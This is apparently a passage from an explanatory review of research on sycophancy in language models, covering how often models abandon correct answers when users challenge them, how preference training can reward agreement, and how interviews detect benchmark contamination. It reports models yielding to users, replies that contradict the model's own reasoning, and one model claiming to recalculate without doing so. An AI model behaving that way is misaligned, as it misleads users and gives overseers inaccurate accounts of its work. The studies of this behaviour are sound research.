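On this assumption, ChatGPT knew only about 28% (0.16/0.58) of the answers it got right. It would not have understood the other 72%, so losing those debates would not be surprising.

The resampling results count against at least the simple form of this explanation. On the Navigate questions that ChatGPT had answered correctly, an average of 93.2% of the new answers were also correct, whereas random guessing would give about 50%. But consistency doesn't show that a model knows the answers, because one that always said "no" would be consistently right on every question whose answer is "no". A better check would be to edit each question slightly so that the correct answer reverses, and see whether the model's answer changes too.

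Wang and colleagues also showed ChatGPT the user's wrong solution outside the debate and asked whether it was correct. On GSM8K, ChatGPT rejected only 64.0% of the wrong solutions, even though it could solve the problems itself. This suggests a weakness in checking solutions. But ChatGPT also failed in the debate on 37.4% of the problems where it had rejected the wrong solution beforehand, so that weakness can't explain most of the failures.

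Before treating a lost debate as evidence of recall, an examiner would need to know how often a model that understands the problem would lose, and nobody measured this in 2023. If such a model lost 30% of its debates and a model that relies on recall lost 50%, the likelihood ratio for understanding after a loss would be 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Someone who started at even odds would still put the probability of understanding at 38%. Wins are also ambiguous, because the user is always wrong and a model that never changed its answer would win every debate. Wang and colleagues point this out, and for that reason they did not instruct ChatGPT to be more defensive.

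The researchers suspected that lack of understanding and later tuning both contributed to the failures. If trainers reward a model for apologising for mistakes it can't identify, it may learn to apologise whenever somebody seems to be correcting it. On this view, a lost debate doesn't show that the model lacked the knowledge to win, and researchers need other evidence to find out why it yielded.

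### Challenges without an argument

An examiner can also challenge an answer without giving a reason. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, called their version the FlipFlop experiment. The model picks an answer from a fixed set, the user questions it in a sentence or two, and the model confirms or changes its answer. They tested ten models on seven tasks, from school science to contract law, in 67,640 conversations. The models changed 46% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by 17 percentage points on average.

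The wording of the challenge made a large difference:

| Challenge | Correct answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 21.4% | 30.6% |
| "Are you sure?" | 24.8% | 36.4% |
| The user has a PhD in linguistics and disagrees | 43.9% | 57.8% |
| The user's teacher said the answer is wrong | 52.2% | 64.2% |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 54.4% | 68.9% |

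The middle column gives the cave rate, the share of right answers that a model abandons after a challenge. This rate more than doubles when the user adds "I don't think so", although this adds no information about the question. The last column gives the share of wrong answers that the model changes, which can exceed the share it corrects because a model can change one wrong answer to another.

The models were more likely to change wrong answers than right ones, so they could partly distinguish doubtful answers from sound ones. Their accuracy fell anyway because most of their answers were right to begin with. GPT-4 began with an accuracy of about 88%, then changed 10.4% of its right answers and 30.3% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it would lose about 9 right ones and gain at most 4.

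FlipFlop is a weaker test of understanding than the debate test. The user offers no argument to refute, so the model can only check its own work. The setup left little room for that, since it limited replies to 200 tokens and half of the first answers were no longer than ten words. A student who had to answer that briefly and then heard the teacher disagree might also doubt the answer.

Laban and colleagues also trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on invented conversations in which it confirmed right answers and corrected wrong ones. The best version lost 3.8 points of accuracy after a challenge, compared with 9.5 before the training, while its accuracy on the first answer hardly changed (59.5% compared with 60.6%). A model's initial accuracy and its tendency to keep its answers when challenged can therefore change somewhat independently.

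### Adding a plausible reason

A user who gives a reason might be expected to sway a model more than one who simply names a wrong answer. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, compared the two using probability problems that invite a wrong intuition. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, each with and without a chain of thought. After each problem they added a user's opinion about the answer, in one of three forms:

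| Suggestion | Average relative fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer alone | 11% |
| The same answer with a faulty justification written by the researchers | 7% |
| A wrong solution that a model had produced earlier | 34% |

The researchers' justifications did slightly less harm than no justification, perhaps because a bad argument gives a model something specific to reject. The solutions written by models did far more harm, and Avena and colleagues think this is because those solutions resemble correct ones in form and style.

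The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the conditions also used different wrong answers. The first two used the answer that a person with the wrong intuition would give. The third used a mistake from the best-performing model among those that got the problem wrong. Other models may be prone to the same mistake, with or without an argument for it. To separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the answer, researchers would have to present the models' wrong answers without their justifications.

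The user's opinion was also part of the original question, so the models had not yet given an answer they could abandon. The experiment shows how easily a suggestion can mislead a model while it is solving a problem, whereas a debate tests whether it will give up a solution it already has. Chain-of-thought reasoning did not clearly protect the models from the suggestions.

### How often current models yield

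Recent models still give up correct answers, at rates from close to zero to nearly 100%, depending on the model, the subject and how long the user persists. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment most like the 2023 debates. They had models write arguments of one to ten sentences for the wrong options in 2,052 MMLU questions. In a fresh session, a model answered each question, and if it was right, the researchers showed it an argument for a wrong option and asked again. They did not tell the model that a user disagreed, so that they could test the effect of the argument alone.

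GPT-5.1 switched to a wrong answer in 23.4% of cases. Of the seven models, Qwen3.5-35B switched least often (17.5%) and Llama 3.1 8B, a small and older model, switched most often (97.3%). Argument length made little difference for most models. Telling a model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session raised the rate for all seven, by 7.1 points on average.

These figures can't be compared directly with GPT-4's in 2023, because the subjects are different and each model faced only one challenge at a time. The rate also varied greatly by subject. Averaged over the seven models and all the conditions, it was 20.9% for elementary mathematics and 80.8% for moral disputes. The mathematics figure is more relevant for testing understanding, because a model can check a mathematical argument by redoing the calculation, while a model that changes its answer in a moral dispute may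 be responding sensibly to a good argument for the "wrong" option. The mathematics average includes the very unstable Llama model.

The researchers switched off the models' reasoning modes, which probably made it harder for the models to check the arguments. They also challenged only correct answers, so, as in the 2023 debates, a model that ignored every argument would have got a perfect score.

Other experiments suggest that challenging a model is much more likely to make it abandon a right answer than correct a wrong one. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a Qwen and a Llama model abandoned correct answers at rates of 41.8% and 43.1%, but corrected wrong ones at rates of only 12.5% and 14.0% under the same kinds of pressure. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports a similar pattern for short factual questions, where challenges without content made models abandon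 correct answers, but neither challenges nor asking again led them to correct wrong ones.

Asking only "Are you sure?" may change fewer answers than it did in 2023. It changed 4% to 11% of answers in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), compared with 27.3% in the FlipFlop experiment, although the models and tasks were different. When the user made a false counterclaim, 13% to 27.5% of judgements went from right to wrong. The figure for o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, was 18%.

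### Persistent users

Two rounds of argument may be too few to show how a model behaves when the user keeps arguing. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended the conversation to up to 25 turns. It used questions that contain a false assumption, such as that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. A language model played a user who was sure of the assumption, never conceded, and had to make a new argument at every turn. The conversation ended early if the tested model stated the false assumption as fact.

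The published rates include a few questions on which a model failed to give the correct position in its first reply. Without those questions, the results for the four commercial models are these:

| Model | Correct first replies, out of 100 | Yielded within 5 turns | Yielded within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98 | 23% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 | 40% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92 | 46% | 91% |
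| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94 | 48% | 97% |

A test that stopped after five turns would have missed at least a third of every model's failures, and most of GPT-5.6 Terra's. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether a model had yielded, including in its own conversations. A person checked 50 of the verdicts on these questions and agreed with 86%. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but errors of that size wouldn't change the overall results.

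These conversations test persistence better than they test reasoning. A model can get the fact of how traffic lights detect cars from its training data, so keeping to that answer when challenged wouldn't show that it could work the answer out. It is also debatable how many real users would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns.

On a related task, results for the newest models differ sharply by company. *SayDo* (2026) tests whether models will use a robot to carry out hazardous actions, both when first asked and after pushback if they decline. When controlling the robot step by step, Claude Fable 5.2 followed the original dangerous instruction in 2 of 220 episodes and gave way to pushback in another 54. OpenAI's models didn't give way in any of 1,131 episodes with pushback. Declining a dangerous request is different from defending an answer, so these results don't show how the models would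 respond in a debate about a maths problem.

### The same rate for different behaviour

A model's ranking also depends on what the user says. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of truth. They replayed each conversation with and without the user's challenge, because models sometimes change their answers when simply asked again. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in up to 26% of cases on some of the harder arithmetic problems. The earlier debate and FlipFlop experiments had no such control, so the challenge may not have caused all the changes they counted.

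On questions about whether an action was morally wrong, an opposing opinion moved GPT-5 mini's answers by 38.1 percentage points more than the control, while a mild challenge without an opinion moved them by only 4.7. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers moved less after an opposing opinion (13.1) than after a mild challenge (21.7). Across ten of the models, the ranking under opposing opinions was almost unrelated to the ranking under mild challenges. Claude Opus 5's answers hardly moved in either case.

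Six of the models also answered arithmetic questions that required them to follow two counters through many rounds of updates and say whether one ended above a threshold. On these questions, the researchers could tell whether a model that changed its answer was correcting a mistake or giving in to the challenge. Most of the models ran without extended reasoning, but they could write out their calculations in their replies.

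Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded to a challenge by redoing the calculation. It showed its working in 15% of replies without a challenge and in 70% to 91% under most of the polite challenges, and when it did, it usually reached the correct answer. When presented with an opposing opinion, it gave up wrong answers about 51 percentage points more often than right ones. An examiner would hope to see this from a model that can derive its answers, but a simple count of changed answers would make the model look unreliable.

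Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. In one conversation, it worked through 54 rounds and reached a final value on the correct side of the threshold. When the user disagreed, it said it would recalculate, but it showed no calculation and switched to the other answer with a new, incorrect final value.

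## Why models give up answers they can still derive

Claude Haiku 4.5 had already worked out the counter problem when it gave in, so ignorance is a poor explanation for its change of mind. Huang and Zhang found that when Haiku replied to an opposing opinion without showing any working, it switched sides 98% of the time. Sycophancy explains this better, since the model agreed with the user without being given a reason to. The same may be true of many of the debates ChatGPT lost in 2023. This is a problem for any test that treats a lost argument as a sign that the model had only recalled its answer.

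### How deference changes the evidence

In the earlier probability example, a model that understood the problem passed a follow-up with probability 0.9, and one that relied on recall passed with probability 0.3. Suppose the follow-up is now a challenge, and even a model that understands gives up its correct answer with probability 0.4, while one that relies on recall still fails with probability 0.7. The likelihood ratio of a failure is 0.4/0.7 = 0.57, compared with 0.14 before. After a correct first answer and a failed challenge, the probability that the model understands is 0.38 instead of 0.13.

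This assumes that only models that understand are deferential, which is unlikely. Deference might instead make both kinds of model fail a third of the challenges they would otherwise have passed:

| Assumption | Passes if it understands | Passes if it recalls | Probability of understanding after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deference | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| Only models that understand defer | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
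| Both kinds defer equally | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.35 |

In the last row, deference reduces both chances of passing by the same proportion, so a pass is as informative as it would be without deference, but a failure is less informative.

The examiner would have to measure how often each model defers, because the rate varies widely between models. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), a challenge with no content changed 38.6% of the usable answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 0.8% of those from Gemma 2 9B.

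### How training can reward agreement

Developers commonly tune models on human preferences in two steps. People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the language model to get higher scores from the reward model while keeping its behaviour close to the original. If people tend to prefer replies that agree with the user, the language model can learn to agree.

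Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed an idealised version of this process. Take a prompt that contains a false claim, and suppose that every reply agreeing with it gets the score r₁ and every reply correcting it gets r₀. A standard reward model sets the scores so that

P(people prefer the agreeing reply) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₀)).

Tuning then changes the odds that the model agrees:

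new odds = old odds × e^(β(r₁ − r₀)),

where β is the strength of the optimisation. If people prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time, the exponential is 1.5 when β is 1. A model that agreed with the claim 20% of the time before tuning would agree 27% of the time afterwards. With β at 5, the odds grow by a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and the model agrees 65% of the time. A mild preference can therefore produce a strong habit. But if 60% of people preferred the correction, the same tuning would reduce agreement to about 3%.

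Shapira and colleagues studied prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's own. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models, which are trained to predict which replies people prefer. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers sampled several replies from a model and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased on those prompts and decreased on the others.

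Studies of which replies people choose find a fairly weak preference for agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies by 23 features, then used the labels to predict which reply people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, but no feature changed the probability of a reply being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful replies. Models of the time still apologised readily. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user doubted its answers.

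*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared replies in three preference datasets. The preferred reply was somewhat more often the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 points. This preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right, but in one dataset it reached 23.4 points for false claims about morals and relationships. The researchers suggest that even sensible choices might teach a model to agree too broadly, because agreeing usually earns a reward if users in the training data are usually right.

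Inappropriate agreement may come from a model judge's scores as well as from human preferences. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with such scores. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often when the judge's grading instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy than when the instructions played those values down.

### What happens inside the model

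*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven small open models on MMLU questions preceded by a user's wrong opinion ("I believe the right answer is B"). On average, the models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time. Two of them, OPT and Pythia, had no preference training, so that training can't be the only cause. A weak model may also just copy the option the prompt singles out.

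The researchers then used the logit lens, a technique that converts the activations at each layer into the answer the model would give if it stopped there. Llama 3.1 8B began to favour the right answer at around layers 16 to 19 when the prompt didn't include the user's opinion. When the opinion was included, the model came to favour the user's answer at about the same depth. A strong preference for the right answer never formed in this measurement, although the study's title suggests that the model finds the truth and then overrides it.

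When the researchers copied activations from the run without the opinion into the run with it, Llama's agreement fell by 36%. This is weaker evidence about the cause than it sounds, because they copied the activations at layer 32, the model's last, where its answer is almost settled.

Small differences in wording also affected how often the models deferred. Their rate of agreement was 13.6 points higher on average when the user stated the belief in the first person than when the prompt attributed it to somebody else, but the user's claimed expertise made hardly any difference. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed with false claims 93% of the time when the prompt was casual and 5% when it was neutral. An examiner might therefore get a fairer test by writing "another student got 20" than by writing "I got 20".

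### Reasoning that stays right while the answer changes

In the experiment with opinions, the user gave their view before the model answered, whereas a challenge comes afterwards, when the model may already have worked out the answer. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, looked for signs that a model still had the right answer when it gave in to a challenge.

Each conversation lasted nine rounds. The model answered a question, then received eight challenges in random order, and the question was repeated after each one. Some challenges only expressed doubt. Others insulted the answer, complained of feeling misled, or appealed to experts or majority opinion, and two proposed a particular wrong answer. None gave a reason to change the answer. The main model, Qwen3-32B, can write its reasoning in a separate block before it replies, so the researchers could check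 whether the reasoning and the reply gave the same answer.

The researchers used 700 questions from each of three sets: general-knowledge questions with four options, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU, mostly with ten options) and GSM8K. They also ran the general-knowledge questions without the options. A model judge read the reasoning, but not the question or the correct answer, and reported which answer the reasoning reached. For each question that the tested model first got right and later got wrong, the researchers looked at its reasoning in the round where it first gave up the correct answer.

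| Questions | Reasoning | How often the model gave way | Reasoning still right when it first did |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | On | 12.0% | 50.7% |
| General knowledge | Off | 30.1% | 12.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | On | 17.5% | 50.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Off | 37.1% | 14.6% |
| General knowledge, no options | On | 25.4% | 55.1% |
| GSM8K | On | 4.3% | 32.0% |

One question was where tonsillar tissue is commonly found. After the user wrote "Are you sure?", Qwen went through the options again in its reasoning and settled on C, the correct answer, but then gave D in its reply.

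Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates the gap between what the model works out and what it answers, but their figures suggest that reasoning mostly helped the model keep its answers. On the general-knowledge questions, the share where the model's text reached the right answer but its reply was wrong rose from about 4% with reasoning off (12.8% of the 30.1% where it gave way) to about 6% with reasoning on. All other cases of giving way fell from about 26% to 6%, so the mismatches make up half of a much smaller total. With reasoning off, there is also no separate reasoning block that could contain a right conclusion alongside a wrong reply.

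The effect was smaller on GSM8K, probably because the last step of the arithmetic is the answer, so a reply can't easily reason correctly and then give a different one. The GSM8K figure is also the least certain of the six, because Qwen gave up its answer on only 25 problems. Its reasoning was still right on 8 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 52%. The MMLU-Pro result with reasoning on is 20 cases out of 40.

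Results for other models rest on even fewer cases. When GPT-OSS-20B, which also reasons in a separate channel, gave up its answer on MMLU-Pro, its reasoning was still right in 9 of 17 cases. For Gemma 4 31B, which wrote its reasoning as part of its reply, the figure was 2 of 9.

Because the judge was Qwen3-32B itself, the researchers had GPT-4o read a sample of the same reasoning. In 100 cases where Qwen had found the reasoning right and the reply wrong, GPT-4o found that the reasoning reached the same conclusion in 86, no clear conclusion in 13 and a different one in 1. When the model had kept its right answer, GPT-4o never found the reasoning unclear. So in some mismatches the reasoning was probably undecided rather than firmly right. Both judges were also given at most 6,000 characters of reasoning, and if this cut off the end of a long passage, they would have missed a late change of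 answer.

Chance may also explain part of the result. In 80 of the mismatches, the researchers stopped the model just before it named an option and found that the right option had an average probability of 0.82. A model that picks words at random according to their probabilities will sometimes name a wrong option at that point, and this analysis includes only cases where it did. Repeating the question without a challenge would show how often that happens, but Li and colleagues do not report doing so. Chance alone, however, would not explain why the mismatches were concentrated in the rounds where the user named a wrong answer.

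Marking the model's reasoning instead of its reply may not give a more accurate result. Li and colleagues tried a similar approach by having the model rewrite its reply to match its reasoning whenever the two disagreed. On the general-knowledge questions, the answer went from right to wrong in 56% of these cases and from wrong to right in only 13%. After several challenges, the reasoning mentioned the user's answer as well as the right one, and the model often picked the wrong one when it rewrote its reply.

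A correct conclusion in the reasoning shows that the model retained the answer, but not that it understood it, because a model can recall where tonsils are and write it down. The GSM8K cases would be better evidence, since the reasoning there usually contains a calculation, but there were only eight.

### Room to check the answer

A model that must answer a challenge in a sentence or two has little chance to redo its work. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) varied how long the reply could be. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU and ARC-Challenge, a school science test. The user then said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model wrote a reply of limited length before giving its final answer. Lee recorded the cave rate and the correction rate, which is the share of wrong answers the model corrected.

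| Model and questions | Maximum reply, in tokens | Cave rate | Correction rate | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B, ARC-Challenge | 1,024 | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

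With longer replies, the Qwen models corrected far more mistakes, while their cave rates changed much less. Random guessing can't explain the improvement. If Qwen3-4B had dropped every wrong answer and picked one of the other three options at random, it would have corrected about 33% of them. It corrected 43.2%, with no new information and with Qwen's separate reasoning mode switched off.

The net effect of a challenge depends on three numbers. Let a be the model's accuracy before the challenge, c its correction rate and k its cave rate. The model gains a share c of the answers it had wrong and loses a share k of those it had right, so its accuracy changes by

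(1 − a)c − ak.

This is positive when c is greater than a(c + k), that is, when a is below

c / (c + k),

which is the break-even accuracy. For Qwen3-4B with long replies to MMLU questions, a = 0.66, c = 0.432 and k = 0.136. The model gains 0.34 × 0.432 = 0.147 and loses 0.66 × 0.136 = 0.090, a net gain of 5.7 points. Its break-even accuracy is 0.432/0.568 = 0.76, so the same rates would produce a loss on a test where it started at 80%.

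The net change in accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well a model tells good answers from bad ones. When challenged, OLMo-2 abandoned correct answers less often on ARC-Challenge than on MMLU and corrected a larger share of its mistakes, yet its accuracy seemed to fall on ARC-Challenge and rise on MMLU, though both changes are small enough to be noise. This is because it began with 76.6% of the ARC-Challenge answers right, compared with 59.0% on MMLU, so it had more correct answers to lose. The 2023 FlipFlop experiment limited replies to 200 tokens, which may have made challenges look more harmful than they need to be.

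OLMo-2 also opened 80% of its long replies to MMLU questions with a concession such as "You're right", but it gave up fewer than 20% of its correct answers. An examiner who counted concessions would therefore overestimate how often the model gave up a correct answer.

Lee's models have at most 8 billion weights, and all the questions were multiple choice. The balance between caving and correcting is much worse on open factual questions, where the Qwen model's rates in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* give a break-even accuracy of only 0.23. Thinking for longer can help a model eliminate options or redo a calculation, but it can't supply a composer's name that the model never learned.

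### When the user names an answer

Many challenges do two things at once, telling the model that it is wrong and giving it another answer. The October 2026 study *Not One Belief* separated these by changing only the user's second message. Qwen2.5-7B had answered 200 trivia questions, 119 of them correctly:

| User's second message | Wrong answers corrected, out of 81 | Right answers lost, out of 119 |
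|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 0 | 5 |
| Says the answer is wrong | 12 | 71 |
| States the correct answer | 57 | 10 |
| States a plausible wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Says the answer is wrong and states the correct one | 65 | 15 |
| Says the answer is wrong and states a wrong one | 0 | 30 |

The study concludes that the model changes its answer because of the answer the user states, not the user's attitude. This fits the cases where the model corrected a wrong answer, but not those where it gave up a right one, because it gave up 71 right answers when simply told that it was wrong. Surprisingly, the model gave up more right answers when the user stated a wrong answer without disagreeing than when the user also disagreed. Most of the right answers recorded as lost after the user stated the correct one are probably scoring errors.

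If an examiner names the correct answer and the model adopts it, the model has shown only that it can copy. When the user only repeated the question, started a new chat or let the model abstain, the model corrected at most three of the 81 mistakes, even when the user kept asking until the tenth turn.

The study also tested whether the model's confidence shows what it still believes. It compared four measures: the model's stated confidence, the probability it assigns to the words of its answer, the output of a classifier trained on its activations, and the probability it assigns to "true" when asked whether its answer is true. These measures often disagreed. When the user just asked again, stated confidence fell by 0.10 on average, while the probability of the answer's words rose by 0.14.

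The last measure gives the best indication that a model can yield without being persuaded. When the user argued for a wrong answer and the model switched to it, the probability of "true" fell by about 0.85. The model gave the new answer but, when asked directly, rated it as probably false. This measure also separated right answers from wrong ones about as well after the user's message as before, whereas the probability of the wording became much less reliable. The result comes from about 30 switched answers by one small model, so it may not hold generally, but it suggests an easy follow-up test of asking a model that has just yielded whether its new answer is true.

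Uncertainty only partly explains why models give in when challenged. Huang and Zhang found that opposing opinions swayed models far more on moral questions that the models answered inconsistently across runs. But in Lee's experiment, a challenge still led Qwen3-4B to abandon 11.3% of the correct answers to which it had assigned a probability of at least 90%.

### Challenging wrong answers too

A model that never changes its answer would get full marks on a test that challenges only right answers, as it would have in the 2023 debates. The examiner can detect such a model by also challenging wrong answers, because its correction rate would be zero. A model that always changes its answer when challenged would fail on the right answers, and might correct some wrong ones by luck.

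The examiner has to challenge right and wrong answers in the same words. Suppose one model correctly answers 5 to Betty's problem and another answers 20, which is what she would need if her grandparents also gave her 15 dollars. If the examiner tells both "I don't think that's right, please check it", the wording doesn't reveal which answer is wrong, and a model that can solve the problem should keep the 5 and replace the 20. The examiner also has to challenge both right and wrong answers often enough that a challenge is not itself a sign of a mistake.

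Strong models make few mistakes on school arithmetic, so the examiner may have to plant some. Huang and Zhang did this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on their counter problems. They replaced the model's earlier answer with a complete written calculation, either correct or with an error in one round, and then challenged the model in two ways. Under the two challenges, Sonnet abandoned the correct calculation in 6% and 4% of its replies and corrected the faulty one in 57% and 38%. This is much better evidence that it can check a derivation than a low rate of abandoning correct answers would be on its own. A detailed wrong calculation was still harder for it to reject than a wrong result alone, and the experiment covered only 21 combinations of problem length and threshold.

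Models can also give up a right answer by switching to "uncertain" rather than to the wrong answer. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 12,165 yes-or-no questions with and without a user's mistaken belief. With reasoning off, the belief turned 12.1% of DeepSeek's right answers into wrong ones and 18.4% into "uncertain". A test that counted only reversals would have missed more than half of the right answers DeepSeek gave up.

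### Training models to hold firm

Developers can train a model to resist challenges without teaching it anything about the questions. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes one method. The researchers added to each question a sentence in which the user favours a wrong answer, then trained the model to give the same response it had given to the original question. They tested it on MMLU questions with the same kind of suggestion. A model trained this way may pass such a test because it has learned to ignore the user.

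This makes a pass much less informative. Suppose that after such training, a model that understands defends its correct answers with probability 0.95, and one that relies on recall does so with probability 0.85. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then only 1.12. After a correct first answer and a successful defence, the probability that the model understands is 0.54 instead of 0.76. Outsiders often don't know whether a commercial model has had such training.

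Training a model to hold firm can also make it reject good corrections. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted a user's correct answer only 27.4% to 46.7% of the time when their own answer was wrong. Prompting can have a similar effect. In *FIGS* (2026), a prompt emphasising facts made every model tested less sycophantic, but it raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate from 5.5% to 41.8% in cases where the user deserved some validation.

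In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) challenged models' right answers with a wrong suggestion and followed their wrong answers with a reference note containing evidence. After training to keep right answers under pressure, Llama 3.1 8B gave in 32.9 points less often on a fact-checking set, but it also used the evidence to correct itself 53.7 points less often. The training made models less likely to give in for 12 of 16 combinations of model and question set. In 9 of those 12, it also reduced their use of evidence in at least one of two formats, sometimes by only a point or two. On the mathematics set, the evidence was a worked solution, so a model could correct itself just by reading off the result.

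Training on both kinds of example improved both behaviours in 9 of the 16 combinations, so the conflict is not inevitable. Ma and colleagues found that yielding and updating rely on many of the same neurons, which may explain why the conflict is common. Similarly, when Lee added a fixed vector to the activations of Qwen3-4B, caving fell from 6.1% to zero, but corrections also fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. The model had to answer without reasoning first in that test. In Lee's other experiments, the signs of a shared tendency to change answers disappeared once the models could write full replies, so training that lets a model check its work before it answers might do less damage.

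## Follow-up interviews built on benchmark questions

A model that has learned to stick to its answers can pass a challenge by repeating itself. Repetition is less useful in an interview, because each question needs an answer the model has not yet given. In *KIEval*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024) turned benchmark questions into interviews to compare how often a model answers the questions correctly with how well it can discuss them. They hoped the comparison would show whether a correct answer came from recalling the benchmark or from knowing the subject.

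### How a KIEval interview works

Each interview needs an examiner to ask the candidate questions and a model judge to mark the replies. Yu and colleagues used GPT-4 for both jobs but gave it separate instructions for each, so another judge can mark the same transcript later.

They took 200 questions from each of five multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and ARC-Challenge, and used only questions that GPT-4 itself could answer. The candidate chooses an answer, and the examiner asks about the thinking behind it. The examiner reads each reply before writing the next question, for up to five rounds. After every reply, the judge gives marks from 1 to 4 for accuracy, logic, relevance, coherence and conciseness, and an overall mark. The judge can end the interview early if the candidate goes off topic, repeats itself, sends an empty reply or starts playing the wrong role.

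The examiner's instructions describe the candidate's answer as "likely to be incorrect", even when it is correct. This may help the examiner use the same tone for right and wrong answers. But it also makes every interview partly a challenge to the candidate's answer, so a candidate that defers to the examiner can lose marks.

### Which rounds should count most

KIEval combines the marks into a weighted average:

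score = Σ sᵢwᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−i/n)

Here sᵢ is the mark for round i, rescaled so that full marks are 1, and n is the number of rounds. With five rounds, the weights are these:

| Round | Weight | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 29% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 23% |
| 3 | 0.55 | 19% |
| 4 | 0.45 | 16% |
| 5 | 0.37 | 13% |

A candidate that gets full marks in the first three rounds and nothing afterwards scores 0.71. One that gets nothing in the first two rounds and full marks in the last three scores 0.48. An unweighted average would give both 0.60.

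This seems backwards for a test of understanding. A memorised answer or explanation helps most with the first questions, because they are closest to the benchmark item. A candidate that runs out of things to say after round three seems more likely to be relying on recall than one that starts badly and recovers. However, later questions may drift from the original subject, and a candidate that makes an early mistake may spend the rest of the interview dealing with it.

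Yu and colleagues justified the weights by comparing KIEval scores with human ratings. The correlation was 0.77 with the weights and 0.73 without them. That difference is small for about 100 conversations, and the raters judged the quality of the replies, not whether the model had memorised anything. A more relevant check would be to interview models known to have memorised the benchmark and see which rounds best distinguish them from models that have not. Yu and colleagues trained such models, but they published scores for whole interviews rather than for each round.

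### Training models on the test answers

The researchers started with Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model that had not been tuned for chat, and made three versions of it. They tuned the first, a control, on ordinary chat transcripts. For the second, they added the ARC-Challenge test questions and answers to the chat tuning. They trained the third on the test material as plain text, to imitate contamination during pretraining, and then gave it the same chat tuning as the control. For comparison, they also interviewed Meta's own chat version of the model.

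| Model | Accuracy on ARC-Challenge | Interview score | Accuracy of replies | Relevance | Coherence | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52.8% | 66.3 | 61.7 | 84.4 | 69.2 | 70.6 |
| Test answers in fine-tuning | 69.8% | 56.1 | 52.8 | 72.8 | 60.2 | 57.7 |
| Test answers in pretraining | 76.8% | 51.2 | 50.8 | 65.6 | 54.5 | 49.0 |
| Meta's chat version | 57.8% | 77.9 | 75.3 | 90.1 | 80.2 | 74.0 |

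Contamination raised accuracy on the benchmark by 17 and 24 points but lowered the interview scores. The leaked answers therefore didn't help in the interviews, which is an advantage over the static benchmark. Interview scores also fell after a leak that a standard detector, Min-K% probability, missed. The detector separated leaked questions from others well when the leak came in pretraining, with an AUC of 0.89, but its AUC was only 0.54 when the leak came in fine-tuning. (The AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random leaked question above a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because fine-tuning trains the model only on the short answer, so the probability it assigns to the question's wording doesn't change.

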